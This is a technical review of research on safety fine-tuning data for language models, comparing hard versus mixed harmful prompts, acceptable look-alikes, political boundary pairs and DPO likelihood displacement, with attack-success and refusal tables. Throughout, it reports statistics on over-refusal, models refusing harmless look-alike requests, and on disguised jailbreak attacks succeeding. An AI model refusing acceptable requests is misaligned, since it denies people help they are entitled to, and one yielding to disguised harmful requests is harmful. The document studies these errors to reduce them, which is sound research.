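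Each result comes from one training run, so some differences may be due to chance. Zbib and colleagues repeated their best mixed runs three times, and refusal of harmful prompts had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 1.1 points. By that rough standard, the gaps of 2.8 and 3.4 points in attack success between the two mixed sets are probably real, but the one-point gap between Hard and Random on the 8B model could be chance. Both models are also small Llama 3 models, so the pattern may not hold for larger or newer ones.

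### Is mixed training strictly better?

Hard-Mixed has less over-refusal than Hard but more successful attacks, so neither dominates the other. Under the usual definition, which Zbib and colleagues state, one result dominates another if it is at least as good on both errors and better on one. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless write that the mixed sets give "strictly better" trade-offs than the harmful-only sets, with a small increase in attack success.

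The better choice depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a service receives equal numbers of attacks and acceptable look-alikes like those in WildJailbreak. For every 100 of each, moving the 8B model from Hard to Hard-Mixed allows 3.0 more harmful answers and prevents 34.8 wrongful refusals, which is worthwhile unless one harmful answer is worse than about 12 wrongful refusals. Choosing Hard-Mixed over Random-Mixed prevents 2.8 harmful answers and causes 19 more wrongful refusals, which is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least 7 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If look-alikes outnumber attacks by ten to one, both thresholds are ten times higher.

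Mixed training ought to outperform simply sending each prompt at random to either the original model or the one trained on Hard. If 43% of prompts go to the Hard model, refusal of look-alikes on the 8B model is 0.57 × 22.4% + 0.43 × 83.8%, or about 49%, the same as with Hard-Mixed. Attack success is then about 7.4%. The table shows the same comparison for each mixed set.

| Model and test | Training set | Look-alikes refused | Attack success | Attack success with random routing |
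|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, WildJailbreak | Hard-Mixed | 49.0% | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| | Random-Mixed | 30.0% | 7.9% | 10.3% |
| 3B, WildJailbreak | Hard-Mixed | 66.2% | 3.4% | 7.1% |
| | Random-Mixed | 52.4% | 6.8% | 10.5% |
| 8B, WildGuardMix | Hard-Mixed | 51.2% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| | Random-Mixed | 39.8% | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| 3B, WildGuardMix | Hard-Mixed | 72.5% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| | Random-Mixed | 54.5% | 3.8% | 3.6% |

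Random routing is a useful baseline because it requires no ability to tell harmful prompts from look-alikes, though it would be a poor defence in practice because an attacker could resend a prompt until it reached the weaker model. Mixed training clearly beats random routing on WildJailbreak, which supplied the training prompts. On WildGuardMix, mixed training does about as well as random routing on the 3B model and worse on the 8B model. Much of what the models learned about telling the two kinds of prompt apart may therefore be specific to WildJailbreak.

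Random-Mixed left the 8B model worse than before training on both WildGuardMix measures. Attack success rose from 3.2% to 4.4%, and refusal of harmless look-alikes rose from 20.2% to 39.8%. With Hard-Mixed, attack success was only 0.3 points lower than before training, although Gupta and colleagues describe the results on all three safety tests as still "well below" the original model's.

### Failing often is different from causing severe harm

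The harmful rate counts every harmful answer equally. A disguised request for insults and a disguised request for weapon instructions both have a rate of 0.5 if half of the model's answers to each are harmful. Hard selection could favour mild requests if the model refuses severe ones more reliably, or severe requests if they happen to be better disguised. Gupta and colleagues don't report the severity of the selected prompts, but they list it as something a future measure of hardness should include.

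No published experiment appears to have compared mildly harmful training data with extremely harmful data while keeping everything else the same. Two experiments varied other properties of the harmful examples, and both found that the kind of example matters.

*WildTeaming at Scale* compared training on direct harmful requests with training on disguised ones. Its researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 base model on 300,000 general examples plus direct harmful requests, disguised ones, or both. They made the disguised requests by rewriting direct ones, so the underlying harm should be similar. The first column of results comes from HarmBench, a test of harmful requests used here without disguises, and the other two come from WildJailbreak.

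| Harmful examples added | Attack success, direct requests | Attack success, disguised requests | Look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Direct | 5.0% | 58.2% | 2.0% |
| Disguised | 32.1% | 1.0% | 54.8% |
| Both | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |

After training on disguised requests, the model still answered 32.1% of direct ones, compared with 5.0% after training on direct requests. The models that Gupta and colleagues used had already learned to refuse most direct requests, which probably explains why training them only on hard prompts caused no similar weakness on ClearHarm. Easy harmful examples may be unnecessary for a model that already refuses such requests, but a base model seems to need both easy and hard ones.

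The other experiment separated harmful facts from harmful intent. *Equilibrate RLHF* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts acetaminophen, a common painkiller, with acetomorphine, another name for heroin. A question about acetomorphine may show no bad intent, but a model has to know what the word means to respond safely. Other prompts, such as a request for a sarcastic insult, express malice without mentioning anything dangerous.

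Tan and colleagues ran preference training with 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 examples of harmful intent, and increased the number of examples involving harmful facts from zero to 100,000. Adding examples involving harmful facts at first improved safety on both kinds of prompt. Safety on prompts with harmful intent then levelled off, while safety on prompts involving harmful facts kept improving. Using more than 3,000 examples of harmful intent brought little further benefit.

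They attribute the slower progress on factual prompts to missing knowledge. In support, they report that one trained model's share of safe responses on these prompts rose from 73% to 90% when it could look up information and review its own answer. Some prompts may therefore be hard because the model doesn't understand them, and training it to refuse more won't fix that. However, the experiment doesn't compare levels of severity, because neither kind of prompt is consistently milder. The factual category, for example, includes both racial slurs and child exploitation.

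### Choosing by difficulty or by variety

Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2025), in *UnsafeChain*, looked for prompts that drew unsafe responses from an 8B reasoning model, then used GPT-4.1 to rewrite those responses to make them safe. The full dataset has 13,604 examples and also covers mathematics, coding and factual questions.

From this they drew two sets of 1,000 examples, one at random and one only from cases where the original response was unsafe or wrong. They trained three reasoning models on each set and measured the share of safe responses.

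| Model | Test | Before training | Random 1,000 | Hard 1,000 | All 13,604 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | WildJailbreak | 64.8% | 65.6% | 73.6% | 77.2% |
| | StrongReject | 31.6% | 35.0% | 44.0% | 49.0% |
| 7B | WildJailbreak | 60.8% | 61.6% | 62.0% | 74.8% |
| | StrongReject | 32.0% | 26.0% | 30.0% | 58.0% |
| 1.5B | WildJailbreak | 38.4% | 37.2% | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| | StrongReject | 9.0% | 7.0% | 9.0% | 48.0% |

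Selecting hard prompts clearly helped only the 8B model, whose failures had determined which prompts counted as hard. This fits the idea that prompts that are hard for one model may not be hard for another. But part of the gain on StrongReject, a set of requests that violate usage policies, may have come from training on more StrongReject prompts. The hard set includes 126 of them, while a random 1,000 prompts would include about 16.

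Tomar and colleagues also compare their hard set with STAR-1, another safety dataset of 1,000 examples, and report better results with their own on 21 of 36 measures. This is weak evidence about hard prompts, because the measures include mathematics and coding and the two datasets differ in much more than difficulty. They also didn't test over-refusal, so the 8B model could have become safer on these tests partly by refusing more in general, as Gupta's models did.

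Examples can also be selected for variety. In *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) added between 50 and 1,000 of Bianchi's safety examples to 20,000 general instructions for fine-tuning Llama 2 7B. One selection method drew evenly from each category of harm and used only refusals of harmful instructions. Another chose the examples whose embeddings were closest to the average for their category. The table shows attack success on the disguised prompts in SALAD-Bench, a broad safety test.

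| Selection | 50 examples | 100 | 150 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.7% | 38.7% | 27.4% | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Even across categories, refusals only | 46.9% | 31.4% | 20.4% | 11.9% | 6.3% |
| Most typical of each category | 48.1% | 28.6% | 23.9% | 14.6% | 8.7% |

Typical examples worked better than random ones in the smallest sets but lost their advantage at 250 examples. Sorscher and colleagues found a similar reversal in image classification, where easy examples were more useful when data were scarce. But typical examples aren't necessarily easy, and Pham and colleagues didn't measure difficulty.

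Drawing evenly from every category did better than random selection at every size in the table, although the difference at 1,000 examples is within the reported margins of error. Some of the benefit came from using only refusals. With 150 examples, the result was 20.4% with refusals only and 23.4% without that restriction.

The number of examples had a larger effect than how Pham and colleagues chose them. Going from 150 to 250 random examples cut attack success by 13 points, while the best selection method cut it by 7 with 150 examples. Larger sets also caused more over-refusal on XSTest, so careful selection is most useful when a developer wants to keep the safety set small.

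## Do acceptable look-alikes reduce over-refusal, and what do they cost in safety?

Acceptable look-alikes are useful in refusal training if they teach the model what separates them from harmful requests. If they only make the model refuse all kinds of requests less often, developers could get the same effect by training on fewer refusals. To find out which has happened, developers need to test the model on both sides of the boundary, preferably with pairs of requests that differ in little besides whether they are harmful.

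### Minimally edited pairs and their limits

Researchers first built such pairs for simpler text classifiers. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite positive film reviews as negative ones, and the reverse, while changing as little as possible. If most horror films in a dataset have bad reviews, a classifier can learn to treat the word "horror" as a sign of a negative review. In an edited pair, the word appears once with each label, so it no longer predicts the label. The table shows the accuracy of a small neural network trained on 1,707 original reviews, their edited versions, or both.

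| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The network trained on original reviews did little better than guessing on the edited ones. Training on both kinds of review fixed this, though the combined set was also twice as large.

Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, instead tested models on edited examples. They made small manual changes to test examples from ten language datasets, usually changing the correct answer. Models' performance fell by up to 25% on the edited examples.

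Later work showed that training on pairs can teach too narrow a rule. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, describe a pair of sentences that differ only in whether the verb is "eating" or "drinking". Every other word appears with both labels, so a simple classifier learns to use only the verb and fails when the number of children in the sentence changes instead. They prove that, for a linear model, training on such pairs works less well than training on unpaired data if the unedited relevant features carry more signal than the misleading ones.

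They also trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on pairs made by inserting words scored 79.3% on other insertions but only 55.0% on edits involving negation. Models trained on the same amount of unpaired data scored 74.9% on insertions and 69.3% on negation. Accuracy on a different dataset rose as they added more kinds of edit to the training data.

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, trained detectors of sexism and hate speech on edited pairs. The detectors were more accurate on data from other sources but wrongly flagged more harmless posts that mentioned gender or identity, a problem closer to over-refusal. A more varied set of edits reduced these errors.

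Refusal training could fail in the same way. If every pair about a locked cabinet differs only in whether the person has permission, a model could learn to refuse based on permission alone, regardless of what the person plans to do with the contents.

### Look-alikes in WildJailbreak

In the 2024 WildJailbreak experiment described earlier, a Llama 2 model trained with only harmful requests added refused more than half of the look-alikes written like jailbreaks. The researchers also trained versions that included the dataset's acceptable prompts, with about 50,000 examples of each type.

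| WildJailbreak examples added | Attack success, direct requests | Attack success, disguised requests | Disguised look-alikes refused | XSTest safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| Harmful only, direct and disguised | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| Direct only, harmful and acceptable | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Disguised only, harmful and acceptable | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
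| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% |

Training on the acceptable prompts as well as both kinds of harmful prompt cut the refusal rate for disguised look-alikes from 54.4% to 1.6%, and raised the success rate of disguised attacks only from 0.2% to 1.7%. The model therefore learned to distinguish harmful prompts from acceptable look-alikes, at least for prompts like those in its training data. On a separate set of jailbreaks written by people, the attack success rate fell from 36.7% to 14.0%.

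The mixed sets of Gupta and colleagues reduced over-refusal much less, but they contained about 1,200 acceptable prompts instead of 100,000. Gupta and colleagues also started from chat models that had already learned to refuse, so the number of examples may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Boundary pairs about politics

López-Ávila and colleagues tested pairs that are much closer together. Their policy allows factual questions about politics but forbids help with propaganda, targeted manipulation and similar persuasion. To build the data, a language model divided politics into subtopics, listed things people might want to do within each, and wrote requests in the voices of 38 invented characters, from moderates to extremists.

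A second step turned each harmful request into a boundary pair, made up of a harmful paraphrase and an acceptable request for factual, historical or explanatory information on the same subject. In one pair, the acceptable request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in carrying out a refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that the Force enforced the policy maliciously. The targets were a clear violation in 40% of pairs, a borderline one in 40%, and a mixture in the rest.

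Their main experiments train on the original harmful requests, not the paraphrases, and add about 5,000 acceptable halves. The penalty that keeps the model close to its frozen copy on acceptable requests is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which at each position is:

penalty = sum over tokens of p₀ × log(p₀ / p)

Here p₀ is the frozen copy's probability for a token and p is the current model's. Suppose the frozen copy gives a 90% chance to an opening that answers the request and 10% to one that refuses it. The penalty is 0.37 if training makes the two equally likely and 1.76 if it reverses their probabilities.

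This loss preserves whatever the model did before, including any unnecessary refusals. It suits Qwen3-8B, which originally refused only 2% of XSTest's safe prompts. A model that already refused many look-alikes would need to be trained on helpful answers instead.

For testing, they built 1,539 further pairs from harmful prompts that an earlier version of their pipeline had produced. After four passes through the training data, the results were:

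| Training data | Harmful halves refused | Acceptable halves refused |
|---|---|---|
| Without pair members | 91.88% | 32.94% |
| With about 5,000 acceptable pair members | 87.72% | 4.16% |

The training set for the model in the first row appears to already include 5,000 ordinary acceptable examples, so the table shows what look-alikes add to a mixed training set. This model is not the refusal-only model that reached 74% on XSTest.

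Wrongful refusals fell from 507 prompts to 64, while missed harmful prompts rose from 125 to 189. This trade-off is much better than refusing less across the board. Sending most prompts at random to a model that answers everything would also reduce wrongful refusals to 4.16%, but only about 12% of harmful prompts would still be refused.

However, the test may make the boundary look easier to learn than it is. In both pairs that López-Ávila and colleagues print, the acceptable half is a question and the harmful half is an instruction to write or advocate something. If this pattern is common, a model could sort the pairs by grammatical form, which is the kind of shortcut that Joshi and He describe. The shortcut would also work on the test pairs, because the same generator made them. Testing the model on harmful requests phrased as questions and acceptable requests phrased as instructions would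 show whether it had learned the policy.

### What the exchange is worth

Whether 443 fewer wrongful refusals justify 64 more misses depends on how common harmful requests are. If h is the harmful share of requests near this boundary, the pairs are worth adding unless a miss is worse than a wrongful refusal by a factor of more than:

(28.78 / 4.16) × (1 − h) / h

The numbers 28.78 and 4.16 are the changes in the two error rates, in percentage points.

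| Harmful share | Wrongful refusals avoided per 1,000 requests | Extra misses per 1,000 requests | Break-even factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 285 | 0.4 | 685 |
| 10% | 259 | 4.2 | 62 |
| 50% | 144 | 21 | 6.9 |
| 90% | 29 | 37 | 0.8 |

If 1% of requests are harmful, the pairs do more harm than good only if missing one harmful request is worse than wrongly refusing 685 acceptable ones. That seems unlikely when the harmful request is for a one-sided political argument, but it could be true when the request is for instructions for a weapon. The pairs are therefore probably most worthwhile where harmful requests are rare and only mildly harmful.

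At the same 1% share, about 3% of refusals would be correct without the pairs and 18% with them, so most refused requests would still be acceptable.

The calculation assumes each person asks only once, but someone who wants propaganda can rephrase the request and try again. If each of five attempts had an independent chance of success, the chance of getting at least one answer would rise from 35% without the pairs to 48% with them. Real attempts are not independent, but repeated attempts still make a small rise in the miss rate matter more.

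### Different acceptable examples fix different errors

Pair members affect how the model answers requests near the boundary but have little effect on its other answers. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B after 12 passes through the data. The last column is the average share of unsafe answers on HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak, three tests of general harm. Before training, this share was 26.3%.

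| Training data | Harmful halves refused | Acceptable halves refused | XSTest safe prompts refused | Unsafe answers, general harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political refusals only | 95.6% | 63.6% | 70.0% | 0.2% |
| Refusals and ordinary acceptable examples | 90.6% | 53.0% | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| The same, with pair members | 87.8% | 4.6% | 13.2% | 18.2% |

Adding pair members cut refusal of the acceptable halves of pairs by 48 points and left refusal on XSTest unchanged. In a second model, a 7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, refusal fell from 82.0% to 28.7% on acceptable halves and from 85.3% to 81.0% on harmful halves. Refusal on XSTest rose from 18.0% to 19.2%.

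The ordinary acceptable examples had a much larger effect on general safety. Adding them raised the rate of unsafe answers from almost zero to 18.5%, most of the way back to the model's original rate. The first row uses a slightly different set of refusals from the other two, but this is unlikely to explain an 18-point gap.

The training data can explain the loss of safety. Its harmful examples all concerned politics, so the model got no new examples of refusing requests about weapons or fraud. It had refused those mainly because it was refusing nearly everything, and the ordinary examples reversed that. Unsafe answers appear to have stayed near zero in runs with pair members but no ordinary examples.

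Training on a wider range of harm should reduce this loss of safety. ThinkSafe, the 2026 method that López-Ávila and colleagues adapted, trains the same base model on general harmful prompts. Its published results show an average of 5.6% unsafe answers on the same three tests and a 1.2% refusal rate on XSTest, although the two teams may have used different test prompts and settings.

They also built FakeHarm, a set of 11,955 acceptable prompts, to reduce refusals triggered by alarming words. It covers 18 kinds of resemblance to harmful requests, such as "shoot" in a game or "liquidate" in finance. Adding FakeHarm to the refusal training data sharply reduced over-refusal on XSTest. They write in the text that it also reduced unsafe answers, but in the caption of their graph that these rose from near zero. The caption is more plausible, because refusal-only training left almost no unsafe answers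 to remove.

The source of the acceptable answers also matters. Another model wrote the original answers for the ordinary examples. Replacing these with Qwen3-8B's own answers to almost the same prompts, checked to exclude refusals, reduced XSTest refusal from 15.2% to 5.2% in one run and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another. Unsafe answers on the general tests rose modestly.

A model's own answers open the way it naturally would, so the penalty probably acts more directly on the choice between answering and refusing. But the replacement changed both the source of the answers and whether they had been checked for refusals. The pair members already came with the model's own answers, and adding the check to them made no significant difference to refusal of acceptable halves. This suggests that the source of the answers mattered more than the check.

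These comparisons are also limited because nearly all the evidence concerns one topic and one base model, and the related datasets don't match exactly. Repeating three of the runs with a second random seed changed XSTest refusal by up to 8 points, refusal of acceptable halves by up to 6.5, and refusal of harmful halves by up to 3.1. The benefit near the boundary is far larger than these changes. The drop of about four points in refusal of harmful halves is only slightly larger than the change between seeds, though it occurred in both models.

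The study also provides little evidence about borderline negatives. The pair generator labelled harmful halves as clear, borderline or mixed, but López-Ávila and colleagues don't compare results by label. A model trained only on the harmful halves refused fewer political test prompts, especially short ones, than a model trained on the original requests. However, they had controlled the length of the original requests but not of the pairs, and the test prompts came from the same process as the original requests.

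### The harmful prompts that drop out

Both kinds of training data can lose their most difficult examples before training starts. To collect refusals generated by the model itself, López-Ávila and colleagues gave the model each harmful request with an instruction to refuse, then checked the response with WildGuard. On the first attempt, the model failed to refuse 8,009 of 40,293 requests (19.88%). A standard pipeline would silently discard these requests, leaving what the researchers call a coverage gap.

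They tried two repairs. One attached a general refusal from another prompt to each failed request. The other asked the model again, up to four rounds in all, with a stronger instruction in the later rounds. This left 79 requests (0.20%) without a refusal.

The discarded requests may be the hardest in the pool, because the model answered them even when told to refuse. Gupta and colleagues' method has a similar gap, but it excluded only five prompts.

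But getting a refusal can also be hard because the request is acceptable. The pipeline generated its harmful requests automatically, and some may be factual questions that the policy allows. Forcing refusals for those would make them mislabelled negatives. Reading a sample of the 8,009 requests would show how common this is, but López-Ávila and colleagues don't report doing so.

It is also unclear which repair works better, and López-Ávila and colleagues don't name an overall winner. With ordinary acceptable examples in the mix, Qwen3-8B refused 84.2% of harmful political prompts when asking again was used and 79.5% when borrowed refusals were used. The order was reversed in the distilled DeepSeek model, which refused 54.4% with asking again and 79.2% with borrowed refusals.

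Borrowed refusals may also increase over-refusal, which would fit Kim and Kim's finding that refusals with no specific reason spread more easily. With externally written acceptable answers, the XSTest refusal rate was 25.2% when the data included borrowed refusals and 15.2% when the failed requests were missing. The difference disappeared when the acceptable examples used the model's own answers.

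### Selecting look-alikes by the model's hidden states

Most acceptable prompts that look harmful don't cause refusals, so training on them may have little effect. Pan and colleagues try to find the prompts that do cause refusals without generating a response to every candidate. Their method, RASS, starts with a pool of harmful prompts rewritten as safe ones. It computes the vector from the average hidden state of harmful prompts to the average hidden state of acceptable prompts that several models often refuse. It then scores each candidate by the cosine similarity between this vector and the vector from the harmful average to the candidate's hidden state.

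The highest-scoring prompts caused more refusals in some models. Llama-2-7B refused 6.0% of the general English pool and 61.3% of the highest-scoring prompts. For an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the refusal rate rose only from 1.6% to 2.1%.

They then used 2,400 selected prompts for preference training, with GPT-4o's response as preferred and the model's own response as rejected. The table compares this with training on randomly chosen prompts from the same pool.

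| Model | Test | Before training | Random prompts | Selected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Their own benchmark | 32.6% | 32.3% | 31.8% |
| | OR-Bench, hard subset | 76.5% | 75.1% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | Their own benchmark | 25.4% | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| | OR-Bench, hard subset | 52.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% |

Selection roughly doubled the reduction in refusals, but even the largest reduction was under three points. The choice of rejected responses may explain why the effect was so small. If Llama 2 refused the training prompts about as often as those in the benchmark, roughly two thirds of the rejected responses were answers rather than refusals. Training on those pairs teaches the model to write more like GPT-4o but doesn't teach it to stop refusing.

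Pan and colleagues conclude that the method preserves safety, but they report no test on harmful prompts after the training. Since over-refusal fell only slightly, any loss of safety may also be small. Without that test, the results could be explained equally well if the model had become slightly less likely to refuse prompts in general, including harmful ones.

### FalseReject and answers that do both

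In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built 16,000 look-alikes by testing candidates on models. One language model writes a prompt that seems dangerous but is harmless, and another judges whether it is unsafe. They keep the prompt only if at least one of a group of models refuses it and a final check confirms that it is harmless. Otherwise the first model revises it. A fixed group of models refused 40% of the finished prompts on average, compared with 12% of those in XSTest and 6% of those in OR-Bench.

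The training responses point out that the request could have a safe or an unsafe meaning, give detailed help with the safe one, explain the concern about the unsafe one, and end with a caution. If asked how to open a locked cabinet, a model trained this way might explain what a locksmith does and warn about other people's property.

Zhang and colleagues trained base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 from FalseReject. The general examples came either from Tulu 3, a broad instruction dataset, or from OpenThoughts, a set of worked reasoning examples. The table shows the share of responses they counted as successful for the two largest models.

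| Model | Training data | Harmful prompts, StrongReject | Harmful prompts, Sorry-Bench | Look-alikes, OR-Bench hard subset | Look-alikes, FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tulu 3 | 99.4% | 91.8% | 53.3% | 65.5% |
| | Tulu 3 and FalseReject | 100.0% | 94.7% | 77.5% | 99.2% |
| | OpenThoughts | 44.7% | 44.4% | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| | OpenThoughts and FalseReject | 99.7% | 96.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
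| Llama-3-8B | Tulu 3 | 99.4% | 94.7% | 44.6% | 57.4% |
| | Tulu 3 and FalseReject | 99.7% | 95.6% | 64.7% | 98.8% |
| | OpenThoughts | 38.3% | 32.9% | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| | OpenThoughts and FalseReject | 100.0% | 97.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Taken at face value, the results show that the look-alikes did not reduce safety. They even made the reasoning models safe, although every added prompt was meant to be acceptable.

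The scoring explains much of this. A safe partial answer, which acknowledges the risk and helps without giving harmful details, counts as a success on both harmful and acceptable prompts. A model that gave such an answer to every prompt would score 100% in every column, even if it couldn't tell harmful requests from acceptable ones. The training responses teach this format, so the near-perfect scores may be partly due to its use on both kinds of prompt.

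A cautious partial answer to a request that seems harmful may be as safe as a refusal, and more useful if the request turns out to be innocent. But someone who has lost a key wants full instructions for opening the lock, without a warning about theft. Reporting full answers, partial answers and refusals separately after training would show how often acceptable requests got complete help.

The gains were also smaller on prompts from another source. With Tulu 3, success rose by 34 and 41 points on FalseReject's own test, but by 24 and 20 points on OR-Bench. These results and the XSTest results for political pairs suggest that developers need several kinds of look-alike. Xue and colleagues needed only 248 look-alikes, but matched them to the harmful prompts in the same training set.

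### When the look-alikes adapt to the model

Recent methods generate look-alikes by testing prompts on a particular model. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) adapts FalseReject's procedure, using one safety-trained model to test whether each prompt draws a refusal and a stronger model to judge whether the prompt is really harmful. In *DACE* (2026), an attacking model rewrites harmless prompts and wins if the defending model refuses a rewritten prompt that a safety classifier still labels harmless. The attacker loses if the defender answers helpfully or if the rewrite makes the prompt harmful.

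Selecting the rewrites that the model refuses is hard-example mining on the acceptable side, and it can concentrate labelling errors as mining does in retrieval. Suppose 5% of rewrites have become harmful, and the model refuses 90% of those but only 10% of the genuine look-alikes. About 32% of the refused prompts would then be harmful. If a judge removed nine in ten of the harmful prompts and kept every genuine look-alike, about 4.5% of the remaining prompts would still be harmful. Training on helpful answers to those would teach the model to comply with requests it had correctly refused.

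## What happens when the preferred and rejected responses are very similar?

Preference training can make a model refuse less often even when most of the preferred responses are refusals. The training widens the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected responses, but if the two are very similar, both can become less likely. Other responses then become more likely, and some of them may be harmful.

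### How both responses can become less likely

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used form of preference training, compares the model with a frozen copy from before training. If p is the probability the model gives a response and p₀ is the frozen copy's probability, the loss is:

margin = log [p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)] − log [p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)]

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

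Here σ is the logistic function, which harm classifiers use to turn a score into a probability, and β sets how quickly the loss falls as the margin grows. Before training, the margin is 0 and the loss is about 0.693. The table shows two ways of lowering the loss by the same amount, using invented probabilities and β = 0.1.

| | Preferred | Rejected | All other responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
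| Before training | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Preferred response gains | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.603 |
| Both responses lose | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.603 |

The margin is 1.90 in both of the last two rows, although the preferred response has become twice as likely in one and a third as likely in the other. The loss also doesn't depend on what the other responses are. If the preferred response is a refusal, most of the 0.89 probability in the bottom row could be on harmful answers.

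*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, defined as a fall in the average log probability of the preferred responses while the loss also falls. It is benign if the responses that become more probable are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

The gradient relation from refusal training shows when it happens. A DPO step pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down with equal weight. If g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of their log probabilities, a small step changes the log probability of the preferred response in proportion to:

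g⁺ · g⁺ − g⁺ · g⁻

The first term is the direct effect of making the preferred response more likely, and the second is the side effect of making the rejected one less likely. Suppose the preferred response's gradient, g⁺, has length 2 and the rejected response's gradient, g⁻, has length 3. If their cosine similarity is 0.3, the net effect is 4 − 1.8 = 2.2, and the preferred response becomes more likely. If it is 0.9, the net effect is 4 − 5.4 = −1.4, and the preferred response becomes less likely. The terms would cancel exactly if the two responses were identical, so the preferred response becomes less likely only when the gradients are similar and the rejected response's gradient is larger.

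### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, training with many examples or long responses, or the supervised training that usually precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues removed most of these factors by running DPO on one randomly chosen prompt with one-token responses. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed. Before DPO, they fine-tuned three small open models on the preferred answers. The table gives the average of ten runs with different prompts.

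| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token, before and at its lowest | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
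| | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", and "maybe", "no" and "never" |

The preferred token lost probability in every run, but the fall was not consistently larger for pairs with similar meanings. In Llama-3-8B, it was largest when Yes was preferred over No. The pairs differed mainly in which tokens gained probability. When the two tokens had similar meanings, some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning, whereas for pairs with opposite meanings it went to harmless variants, such as the same word with a space before it. The results were similar for models trained without the supervised stage and for another preference loss, IPO.

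Razin and colleagues explain this by how a model scores tokens. Each token has a fixed list of numbers, called its unembedding, and its score is the dot product of that list with the model's hidden state. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's.

As an invented example, let the first number represent how negative a word is, with No = (2, 1), Never = (3, 1) and Yes = (−2, 1). No minus Never is (−1, 0), which points away from negative words. Moving the hidden state by this amount changes the scores and probabilities as follows:

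| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −2 | 60% | 10% |
| Never | −3 | 30% | 2% |
| Yes | +2 | 10% | 88% |

The step raises "No" from twice as likely as "Never" to more than five times as likely, which lowers the loss. But since both words are negative, the difference between them mostly encodes "less negative", so "Yes" gains the most probability.

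### A similarity score for longer responses

For longer responses, the theory also depends on the model's hidden states at each position. Razin and colleagues reduce this to the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

H⁺ is the sum of the model's hidden states over the positions in the preferred response, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected one. The formula has the same form as the gradient expression above with the sign reversed, so a higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. If H⁺ is (3, 1), a rejected response with H⁻ = (1, 3) scores 6 − 10 = −4, and one with H⁻ = (4, 1) scores 13 − 10 = 3.

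The derivation assumes that training can change each hidden state independently, and it covers only the immediate effect of one training step. It also replaces a set of coefficients, which were mostly positive in practice, with 1. To check the CHES score, Razin and colleagues trained the model separately on five groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, with each group at a different score level. The probability of the preferred responses rose in the groups with low scores and fell further as scores increased in the others.

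Two simpler measures did not predict displacement. The first was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, and the second compared only the last hidden states. Developers therefore can't reliably find the risky pairs by looking for responses with similar wording.

The CHES score also depends on length. Hidden states from different responses usually point in similar directions, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the sum. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one. For filtering, Razin and colleagues used a version that corrects for length.

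### DPO on refusals that reduced refusal

Razin and colleagues then applied DPO to two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each model, they sampled two of its own responses to each unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and they treated the refusal as the preferred response. If both responses had the same label, they preferred the one that a reward model scored higher for quality.

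Although the aim was to make the models refuse, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops were similar on held-out prompts. The models now answered some prompts that had originally drawn two refusals.

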